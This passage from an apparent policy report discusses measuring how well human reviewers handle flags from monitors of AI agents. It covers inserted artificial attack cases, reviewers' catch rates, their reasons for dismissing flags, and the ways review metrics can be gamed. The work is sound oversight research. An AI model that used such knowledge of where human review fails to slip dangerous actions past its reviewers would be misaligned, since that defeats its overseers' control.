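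The most important of these figures is how reviewers respond to inserted true cases. GovAI warns that the results are informative only if the artificial attacks resemble real ones. Inserting cases also makes true flags more common, so reviewers might perform better than they normally would. In the trajectory example, adding ten true cases to the 58 flags left after the second stage would raise the share of true flags from 14% to about 27%. A developer should therefore publish how many cases it inserted as well as how many of them reviewers caught.

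A developer could also estimate correctable misses by inserting the same kinds of case, unflagged, into the work of people who supervise agents and recording how often they notice the problem. If they caught 5% of the cases, nearly all the monitor's true flags would point to problems they would otherwise miss. Results from Anthropic's testers suggest a catch rate in that range, at least for dangerous commands among routine prompts.

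Recording why reviewers dismiss flags would help distinguish between the explanations. A reviewer might dismiss a flag because the behaviour was harmless, the case looked like an exercise, someone was already dealing with it, or the record was too unclear to judge. If the record was too unclear, the flag needs better evidence rather than a more diligent reviewer. Independent experts would need to check a sample of the recorded reasons, because people don't always give their real ones. For example, doctors who said they would monitor a patient often left no evidence that they had.

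Time per flag is easy to record but hard to interpret, because experienced reviewers work faster. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, whether they take no longer when the agent's work is more complicated, and whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes are higher. Combined with inserted cases, these records could show whether faster reviewers miss more.

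Mitchell and colleagues warn that such measurements are also a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to improve their numbers instead of their reviews. A reviewer whose manager expects ten minutes per flag can leave the case open that long without studying it. Missing an inserted case is harder to disguise, but reviewers who could lose their jobs for missing one might escalate everything to be safe. Developers should therefore publish how often reviewers escalate harmless cases as well as how often they catch true ones.
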